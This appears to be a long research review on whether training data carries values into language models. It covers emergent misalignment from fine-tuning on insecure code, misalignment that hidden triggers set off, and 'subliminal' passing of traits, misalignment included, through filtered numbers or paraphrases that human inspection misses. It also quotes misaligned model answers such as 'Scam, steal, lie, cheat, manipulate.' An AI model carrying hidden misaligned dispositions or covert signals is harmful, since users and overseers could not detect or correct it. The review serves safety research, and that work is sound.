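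Another GPT-4o model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish. The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

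The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on three other datasets for comparison:

| Training set | User's request | Reply | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming task | Code with a security hole | 20% |
| Secure | Ordinary programming task | Code without the hole | No similar effect |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class | The same insecure code | No similar effect |
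| Jailbreak | Something harmful | Compliance | No similar effect |

The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code alone does not cause the effect. The jailbreak set shows that the effect differs from a general loss of restraint. Models fine-tuned on that set complied with harmful requests, while those fine-tuned on insecure code usually refused them but gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

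The educational set is the most relevant to training corpora because its replies contain the same code as the insecure set. If the code alone carried the harmful values, both sets should have had much the same effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. An assistant that gives a teacher insecure code as an example is being helpful, while one that gives it to an unsuspecting user looks careless or malicious.

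One referee objected that this talk of intent treats the model too much like a person. The referee suggested instead that the friendly wording of the educational requests might have outweighed whatever the model would otherwise have learned from the code.

Larger models generally gave misaligned answers more often. GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time, while the supplementary information to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports very low rates for GPT-3.5 and almost none for GPT-4o-mini. Other researchers got rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so the effect isn't specific to code.

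Betley and colleagues also tested a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to see whether the effect depends on earlier training as an assistant. After fine-tuning on code, the model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a template for a web application. They raised the coherence threshold to 95 and checked by hand that the misaligned answers usually contained something worse than a security hole. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the base model gave many misaligned answers, more than the assistant version did in the same template. It didn't give many after fine-tuning on secure code. The exact rates mean little, because the line between insecure code and a harmful answer is blurry. One output, a web script that displays "join my cult", is arguably both. But the result shows that the effect doesn't require assistant training.

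The experiments show that the models are disposed to give harmful answers, but they do not establish that the models pursue harmful goals. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that the models pursue such goals. They note that it made no important difference whether a prompt told the model it would gain or lose points, which is not what we would expect from a system that chose its answers based on their consequences.

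### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later weakened the evidence from the educational set. It confirmed that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this set gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions in their usual form. But wrapping the questions in text about preparing materials for a class raised the rate to 7.1%. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

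This result counts against the referee's explanation, at least in its simplest form. If friendly wording only suppressed the effect, adding it to the test questions should not have made the answers worse. The result also fits poorly with the explanation from intent, since a model that had learned to help teachers should behave best in a classroom setting. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned something harmful from the code and connected it to the kind of request that came before. But 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that GPT-4.1 reached after fine-tuning on the same code with ordinary requests, so the apparent purpose still matters a great deal.

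Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text:

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Usual questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
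| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training mix. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, reducing GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the Python instruction to 0.41%.

The trigger doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

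A fault that appears only around code may matter more in a narrow programming system than in a general assistant, because the programming system normally works with code. A developer who tested such a system with everyday questions in English could find nothing wrong, then deploy it in the setting where the harmful behaviour appears.

### Does the harm come from the code or from earlier training?

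These experiments have two main interpretations. In the first, insecure code expresses disregard for the user, and the model learns this disregard. In the second, the model has already learned from pretraining on human text what malicious or careless people tend to write. Fine-tuning on insecure code then makes it more likely to write like such a person on any subject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of the second interpretation, in which insecure code fits a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant.

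Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The differences in internal activity were similar across four subjects, including code. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that something the model already had can produce the misaligned answers. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the task without becoming misaligned.

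Nadaf also compared the insecure and educational sets directly. The first weight update pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure set, by about 7% of the push that both sets shared. But after 375 steps, models fine-tuned on the insecure set gave misaligned answers no more often (1.8 to 5.2% of the time) than those fine-tuned on the educational set (4.5 to 8.0%). The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o may therefore appear only in more capable models.

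In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the character comes from. In four models fine-tuned on bad advice, they identified features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that had become stronger. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination.

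That fits the second reading well, but fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A possible explanation is that a model learns to represent a villain from a story about one, but learns to speak as a villain from answers written in a villain's voice. Insecure code in an assistant's reply is similar to those answers.

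Leaving out some of the relevant text may not help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models pretrained on different amounts and kinds of writing about AI, including one for which the researchers had filtered out such writing. All four showed emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, so the effect evidently doesn't require stories about evil machines, though the filtered corpus presumably still contained many human villains.

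Some researchers doubt that characters explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the base model's internal representations of the test questions with those of the training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper also finds that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. This account fits the fishing trip and the Python instruction well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that the effect may be confounded with forgetting, since fine-tuning on anything can erase earlier training, and that simple settings such as the learning rate may matter.

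The second reading still seems closer to the truth than the first, because the harm depends so much on the request that came before the code. Nothing in the `copy_file` program mentions hitmen or enslaving humans, so the model must have had some other source for those answers. Fine-tuning on the code made them more likely. Whether we should call the link between the code and those answers a character is less certain.

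### A model that has seen only code

Researchers could test the two readings on a model that has never learned from ordinary human text. They could pretrain it on code alone, then fine-tune one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. If insecure code carries harmful values by itself, the copy trained on it should start doing other kinds of harm. If such harm comes from what a model learned from human prose, that copy should only write insecure programs.

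Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model specialised in code, is not a substitute because it had clearly learned from a good deal of prose. Its misaligned answers included fluent English sentences about death and self-harm.

The experiment would be difficult to design. Public code is full of English comments, documentation and discussion, and the researchers would have to decide how much to remove. They also couldn't ask the finished model about husbands or world rulers. They could instead give it programming tasks unrelated to security, such as calculating a customer's bill, and look for errors. Even then, a model might learn from code alone that programmers who make one kind of mistake tend to make others. Bills that were too high about as often as too low would suggest it had learned carelessness, while errors that always favoured the seller would look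 more like malice.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest published experiment. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language made up of sequences of invented tokens. Each sequence belonged to one of several domains, which correspond to topics, and came with one of several tasks. Every task had two acceptable answers. In one task, the model could repeat either the first or the last step of the sequence. The researchers trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere and labelled the other kind "misaligned", although neither was better or safer. They then fine-tuned it on "misaligned" answers for a single combination of domain and task.

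The "misaligned" answers spread to other combinations, especially those with similar tasks, and spread further from tasks the model had learned well. A habit can therefore spread beyond its training data even in a model that has never been trained on language, including stories about villains. But the answers were harmful only because the researchers labelled them that way, and the researchers had also built the similarities between tasks into the data. In real code, a security hole and an unfair bill may or may not be similar enough for a habit to spread from one to the other.

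## Can data without words carry goals or preferences?

People write code and proofs for other people to use, so a developer looking for neutral data might prefer records with no words and no author, such as telescope readings, random moves in a board game, or patterns generated by a simple rule. Much of this data seems free of anybody's goals. But a list of numbers written by a language model can look just as neutral, and several experiments show that training on such a list can change the preferences another model expresses.

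### Measurements

Polymathic AI, a research initiative launched in 2023, builds models from scientific data instead of text. Its astronomy model, AION-1, learned from telescope images and measurements such as the spectra of stars, according to Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*. Another model, Walrus, learned from physics simulations and predicts how fluids and similar systems move.

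A galaxy's spectrum contains no judgements or plans. People still chose what to measure, as they did with the melting points. For example, the same initiative is modelling active regions of the sun, partly because solar flares can damage satellites and cause blackouts. But the measurements would show very little else about what those people care about. It's also hard to say what a preference would be in a model like AION-1, which estimates properties such as a galaxy's distance and mass.

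### Games played at random and games played to win

Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can collect games by people who were trying to win and also generate games played without any goal. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

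Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small language models to predict the next move in a board game from a bare list of squares. One model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which they describe as "reflecting no strategy". Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The researchers could also work out the position on the board from the model's internal activity, with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares.

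A second model, trained on human games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. The first model had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that random games teach the rules better.

The random games don't show what the players are supposed to aim for. If the rules gave the win to the player with fewer discs, people would play very differently, but random legal games would look the same, because the rule for winning doesn't affect a random move.

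The random games do show the other rules. Although a rule may sound like a value, a model can learn which moves are illegal without learning that anything is wrong with them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the internal activity of such a model separates legal moves from illegal ones and distinguishes three kinds of violation, such as placing a disc on an occupied square. We call these moves violations, but in the training games they are just moves that never happen.

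Games between people contain much more. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The model received only the text of the moves, but it learned to estimate how good the players were. A simple classifier applied to its internal activity could tell weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same network before training. Strong and weak players move differently in the same position only because both are trying to win, and this difference makes estimating skill useful for predicting moves.

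Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine. Subtracting the difference made the model play worse. These are the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Start of the game | Unchanged model | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
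|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the unchanged model played badly after 20 random moves, although it could evidently play much better. Karvonen suggests that it predicts weak moves because the messy opening looks like weak players' work, and the classifier did label 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A system trying to win would play as well as it could from a bad position. So the model seems to imitate people who pursue a goal, and to have learned their level of skill without trying to win itself.

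Purposeful play can also hide gaps in what a model has learned about the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that a model trained on good chess can't tell illegal moves from merely bad ones, since it rarely sees either. They wrote a program that plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. But when each side first made 30 random moves, its success rate against the model trained on human games rose to 86%. That model had mostly stayed in familiar positions before. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), several models that tracked the board almost perfectly in human games also did considerably worse when the moves were random. A model can learn most of the rules from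 either kind of game, but neither kind guaranteed that it would learn all of them.

### Patterns from a simple rule

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on cellular automata before any language, partly because human text contains human biases. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. The grids here had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states per cell, and the update rule was a small neural network with random weights. The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. This improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by up to 6%. They hope that developers will eventually do all pretraining on synthetic data and then add meaning with a small, carefully chosen set of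 texts.

If that worked, the chosen texts would be the main place where values could enter, and someone might be able to read them all. But Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that using some computing power on automata, artificial bracket languages or code before language training never beat using all of it on natural language. They reproduced a 5.4% gain from automata under the original conditions, but the gain disappeared when they changed how they set the model's initial weights. Extra training on automata or brackets did help when a model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once language training began. For now, automata are at best a supplement to text, so a language model that starts on them will still be exposed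 to people's goals when it trains on text later.

The automata themselves contain no aims. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink by half, but this selects for complexity, which is unlikely to teach a model what anybody wants.

Other data without words are less clear cases. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes first-stage training on music and protein sequences as well as automata. People compose music to please or move listeners. Proteins have no author, but on Wright's or Millikan's account they have functions, because natural selection kept the ones that did something useful. So data can carry purposes without words, and even without an author.

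### Does a proof assistant have goals?

Proofs written and checked by machines are another candidate for neutral data, although they contain the word "goal". A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In Lean, a widely used one, the "goal" is the statement that remains to be proved. Someone proving that *n* + 2 is even whenever *n* is even can first move "*n* is even" to the list of assumptions, which leaves the goal "*n* + 2 is even". When no goals remain, the proof is finished.

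A goal in this sense is a specification, much like the test in the sorting function. Lean only checks whether a proof meets it, so it accepts a valid proof even if somebody found it by accident. A program that searches for proofs, by contrast, tries many steps and keeps those that lead to a finished proof, so it selects its outputs for what they bring about, at least within the search. Its proofs are more like moves played to win than like random legal moves.

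But a text can state a goal and reach it even though nobody was aiming at anything. Suppose a program starts with a number and may either double it or add 3. It starts at 5, picks its steps at random, and gets 10 and then 13. Afterwards, it prints:

*Goal: 13. Start: 5. Double: 10. Add 3: 13.*

A program searching for a route from 5 to 13 could have printed the same line. A model trained on millions of such lines would practice choosing steps that lead to a stated number, even if every line came from random steps and a label added later. This corpus could be acceptable to a developer who wants a model never to see anybody's motives, but not to one who wants to exclude all purposive content, since every line shows how to reach a stated end.

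### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Checking the text for purposes and evaluations is not enough when a language model wrote the data. Before Tang and colleagues' experiment with animals and numbers, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. They kept only the sequences that fitted a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384", and used them to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model that was not given the instruction.

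The student came to favour owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version that appeared in Nature in April 2026, says that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. This comparison shows that fine-tuning on a model's numbers doesn't by itself make a student favour owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems.

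More seriously, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code passed its misalignment to its student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked well-intentioned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

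Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed subtle references to owls or harm. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Better evidence comes from changing the student. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier model. If the numbers somehow meant "owl", other capable models should be able to learn this too. The signal therefore seems to depend on how a particular model works inside, and a person reading the numbers has little chance of seeing it.

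### Why the student usually needs the same base model

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about.

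An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*.

1. The teacher learns to like owls, which raises *a* to 1. Its answer about numbers also becomes 1.
2. The student, which still has both weights at 0, learns to give the teacher's answer about numbers.
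3. Both weights contribute equally to that answer, so training raises them equally, until *a* = *b* = 0.5.
4. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although nobody showed it an owl.

Suppose a different model also answers *a* + *b* about numbers, but its liking for owls is *a* − *b*. The same lesson moves both weights to 0.5 and leaves its liking for owls at 0. In a real network, the starting weights determine how the answers to different questions are connected, which is why the theorem requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights.

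Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student learned to classify digits by imitating a teacher, although its training included neither handwritten digits nor the teacher's scores for the ten digits. So the effect doesn't depend on language. The published paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition for the effect slightly more loosely, as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

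The theorem covers only a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many, and moving slightly closer to a teacher need not produce a noticeable preference for owls. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher had only been given an instruction. Its weights were the same as the student's starting weights, so the student's weights had nothing to move towards.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover instructions. They measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in a model's internal activity. When they blocked this shift while the teacher was generating numbers, the numbers lost nearly all their effect on students. When they removed the instruction and added the shift directly, the numbers still transmitted the preference. Fine-tuning gave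 the students a very similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

On this account, the shift makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it produces, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires the shift and, with it, the liking for cats. The same direction would have different side effects in another model. Blank and colleagues found that directions taken from the model OLMo made numbers written by Qwen harder to predict.

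The account also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to Qwen2.5 never made it name the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Blank and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases instead of numbers.

However, they found the effect only with LoRA, as Nief and colleagues had, and only with training algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues' contrary result came from a much smaller model, so it is unclear how often the effect would occur in ordinary training.

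### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

Random-looking numbers leave a model a great deal of freedom, so perhaps a text with a fixed meaning would leave too little for a hidden signal. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this by having GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes, after telling it to love a certain animal. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and they discarded any with a score of 0.95 or less out of 1. For two animals they also used insulting sentences, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table gives the rise in how often students named the animal as their favourite, in percentage points, compared with students of a teacher that had no instruction:

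| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Paraphrases of sentences insulting dolphins increased the preference for dolphins almost as much as paraphrases of sentences about microscopes did. Gisler and colleagues found that only seven of the dolphin paraphrases they checked, or 0.3%, had softened the insults. Mentioning dolphins doesn't by itself explain the increase, since paraphrases the teacher wrote without an instruction had no significant effect. However, the effect was weak or uncertain for three of the five animals, and humans didn't systematically check whether the paraphrases were faithful.

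A student may also pick up something other than its teacher's favourite. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much more probable each possible answer became in the student. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The pattern held when the teachers produced random tokens, chemical symbols or code instead of numbers. Testing a student only for the teacher's favourite could easily miss what it had learned.

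It's also unclear whether "preference" is the right word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in earlier studies liked the concept being tested, so the results can't show whether students acquired the liking or only the concept. A student might name owls as its favourite only because it has become more likely to mention owls in anything it writes. Testing a teacher told to hate owls would help to decide this. If its students also named owls as their favourite, they would have learned the concept but not the attitude. Misalignment is harder to explain as a single concept because it shows up in answers to many different questions. But the students only answered questions, and answers are weak evidence that they were pursuing a goal.

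A teacher model can pass on a trait without writing the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model given an instruction selects from existing data, and the student trained on that selection acquires the trait. As with any choice of documents, the selection can carry values, but here a model makes the choice, and the values behind it may be impossible to see in what it picks. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own outputs, which another model scored. The scores alone could pass on the scoring model's hidden trait.

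### Numbers with a meaning

Betley and colleagues, who studied insecure code, also fine-tuned models on numbers, but people could see what was wrong with their data. Evans explains in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the research, that the team instructed a model to be evil, asked it for sequences of numbers, and left the instruction out of the training set. The sequences contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) also mentions 1488, which combines two neo-Nazi symbols. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on these sequences answered, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

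Evans says the misaligned answers appeared when the test questions were formatted like the training data, as the account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* would predict.

The simplest explanation is that a model trained on text about neo-Nazis associates 1488 with them. If so, the numbers work much as words would, and they should affect any model that has learned the association, whether or not it is related to the model that generated them. They should also have some effect in a prompt, without any training on them. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, put five numbers into a prompt as answers to "Think about a number" and then asked for 20 guests for a dinner party. After numbers with extremist meanings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes listed only Nazi leaders. The more capable Claude Opus 4.6 shifted less, and the smaller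 Claude Haiku 4.5 did not shift at all. Abram thinks that Haiku lacks the cultural associations. By contrast, Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the hidden traits in their data by putting the data in a prompt.

Meaning doesn't fully explain Abram's result, however. Sonnet's guest lists became darker after every set of examples, even lucky numbers, and after nonsense words it often produced nonsense instead of guests. Betley and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out a hidden signal either. A model with an evil instruction wrote the numbers, and if it had the same base model as the one they fine-tuned, part of the effect could have been subliminal. Cloud and colleagues removed the numbers with bad associations and still got misaligned students, so numbers evidently don't need a cultural meaning to cause misalignment.

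### What can someone learn by inspecting the data?

Inspection can confirm that a file contains only numbers in the right format, and a filter can remove numbers such as 666 and 1488. These steps show that the file has no evaluative sentences or well-known codes, but they don't show that a model trained on it will keep the preferences it had.

People who check training data one item at a time can miss a signal even when it has a meaning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies in which training on individually innocuous samples, such as statements of aesthetic preference, led to broad misalignment. Someone who reads the whole set might notice what those samples have in common, whereas reading all the owl numbers doesn't reveal the signal.

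An inspector with access to the base model can do better. Blank and colleagues found that a model predicts its own numbers more easily when they add the direction for the right trait, so an inspector who suspects a liking for owls can test for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions a method that recovers the trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing the transfer, such as adding the teacher's instruction to the training examples, require knowing the trait.

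The same file may also change one model and leave another unchanged, so anyone certifying it as "free of values" would have to specify the base model and training method. Fine-tuning a model unrelated to the one that generated the data is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against numbers like 1488.

The Nature paper suggests that safety checks may need to cover where the data and the models came from. People can check the origin of some data exactly. Anyone who has the rule, the starting grid and the random seed can rerun a cellular automaton and compare every cell. If a model copies melting points from a laboratory's table, people can compare every digit with the original. If every digit matches, and people fixed the rows and their order beforehand, the model could not have added anything. Nobody can check a paraphrase or a program this way, because many versions are equally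 correct and the model had to pick one.

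## Does a model that learns to predict purposeful text acquire purposes?

Most of the text that developers can get comes from people who wanted something when they wrote it. A simple argument suggests that their aims don't matter as long as the text itself sticks to description. It relies on Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is":

1. A purely descriptive corpus contains no statements about what is good or what anyone ought to do.
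2. Descriptive statements never entail such statements.
3. A model can learn from a corpus only what the corpus entails.
4. So a model can't learn values from a purely descriptive corpus.

### From "is" to "ought"

The second step is nearly right, but it has a counterexample. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book with the same title, recounts it and credits the logician Arthur Prior. "The English often drink tea" entails "Either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." If the second sentence is a moral claim, a moral claim follows from a non-moral one. If it isn't, then it and "The English do not often drink tea" are two non-moral sentences that together entail the moral claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

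In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the philosopher Gillian Russell repairs the rule by imagining that all the facts stay the same while the standard for what is ideal changes. This change can make a true normative sentence false, but not a descriptive one. So descriptive premises can't entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee its truth under every standard. Prior's tea sentence falls under this exception. So does the inference that someone who can't swim the Atlantic has no duty to swim it, if "ought" implies "can". A reader wouldn't learn much from such exceptions about what is worth wanting.

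The argument fails at its third step. Russell proves that similar barriers keep particular claims from entailing general ones, and claims about the past from entailing claims about the future. No number of correctly sorted lists entails how to sort the next one, yet a model trained on enough of them will usually sort it correctly. If a model could learn only what its corpus entails, it could not learn to sort new lists or handle any other new case.

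The gap between "is" and "ought" does seem wider than the others when the question is what the data justify. A million sorted lists give us a reason to expect the next one to be in order, but a million returned wallets don't make it even probable that people ought to return wallets. Training, however, changes a model's weights whether or not anything justifies the change, and it produces a disposition rather than a conclusion.

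Suppose a corpus reports, without comment, that thousands of people found a wallet and handed it in. A model trained on it will learn to continue "Ana found a wallet and" with "handed it in". If somebody then lets the model control a robot, the robot may hand in wallets, although the model never inferred that people ought to return them. An equally descriptive corpus in which people stole the wallets could teach the model to steal them.

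Pigden also warns that Hume's rule doesn't support a strong distinction between facts and values. The same reasoning separates general claims from particular ones, but nobody concludes from this that general claims aren't factual.

### How a predictor uses other people's goals

That a model could learn values from descriptions doesn't show that it will. It does have a reason to learn about goals, because they help it predict text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats each piece of text as the work of an author whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which leads to words. If *g* stands for a goal that the author or a character might have, the probability of the next word is

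P(next | context) = Σ*g* P(*g* | context) × P(next | context, *g*).

For each possible goal, we multiply the probability that somebody with that goal would produce the next word by the probability of the goal given the text so far, then add up the results.

Suppose a story begins with Mara leaving her hotel for either the harbour or the station, and the two are equally likely. Then the story mentions that she checked the tide tables, which is four times as likely if she is going to the harbour. At the corner she turns either left, towards the harbour, or right.

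| | Harbour | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the clue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative likelihood of the clue | 4 | 1 |
| Probability after the clue | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "left" with this destination | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the prediction | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The probability of "left" is therefore 0.74. A model that ignored the tide tables would give "left" a probability of 0.5, and its average loss over many such stories would be about 0.69, compared with 0.57 for a model that used them. Training would favour the second model, although nobody labelled Mara's destination or asked for it.

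The formula describes the correct prediction, and a real model may reach a similar answer by shortcuts. But Andreas shows in a small experiment that a predictor can learn to identify the kind of author behind a text. The corpus was an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions. One type of author believed one set of propositions, a second type believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not state their author's type. After a small network had learned to predict the articles, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activity for the first type, it wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time.

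Those authors differed in their beliefs rather than their goals. Andreas also discusses an older network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which the value of a single unit indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. So a predictor can use what it has learned about an author's attitude when it generates text.

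Neither network needed an attitude or a belief of its own. Likewise, every *g* in the formula belongs to Mara, and the model has no destination. But when a model writes the story, each word it picks becomes part of the context. Once it has written "left", the probability that Mara is going to the harbour rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97, and the rest of the story will probably take her there. A model can thus begin without a goal, settle on one partly by chance, and then write as someone with that goal would.

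### Why behaviour doesn't settle what somebody wants

In Mara's story there were only two possible goals, and it was clear how each would affect her route. In general, the same behaviour is compatible with any goal at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They then prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If Mara walks to the harbour every morning, for example, each of these accounts fits:

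| What Mara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be at the harbour | She picks the best way to get what she wants |
| To stay away from the harbour | She always picks the worst way to get what she wants |
| Nothing | She walks there whatever she wants |
| To take each step exactly as she takes it | She does whatever is most rewarding right now |

Watching Mara in more places need not help, because each account can be extended to fit whatever she does next. We might hope to rule out the silly ones by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second account only reverses both parts of the first, which takes very little extra code. The third and fourth can be even simpler than a realistic account of a person, which has to include forgetfulness,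 short-sightedness and other human failings. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the realistic account happens to be very short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of Hume's problem. We can't infer what people want from what they do without an assumption about how rational they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann hold that observation alone can't supply it. In practice, people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. A model can probably learn to apply the same assumptions from a corpus in which people constantly explain and criticise each other's behaviour.

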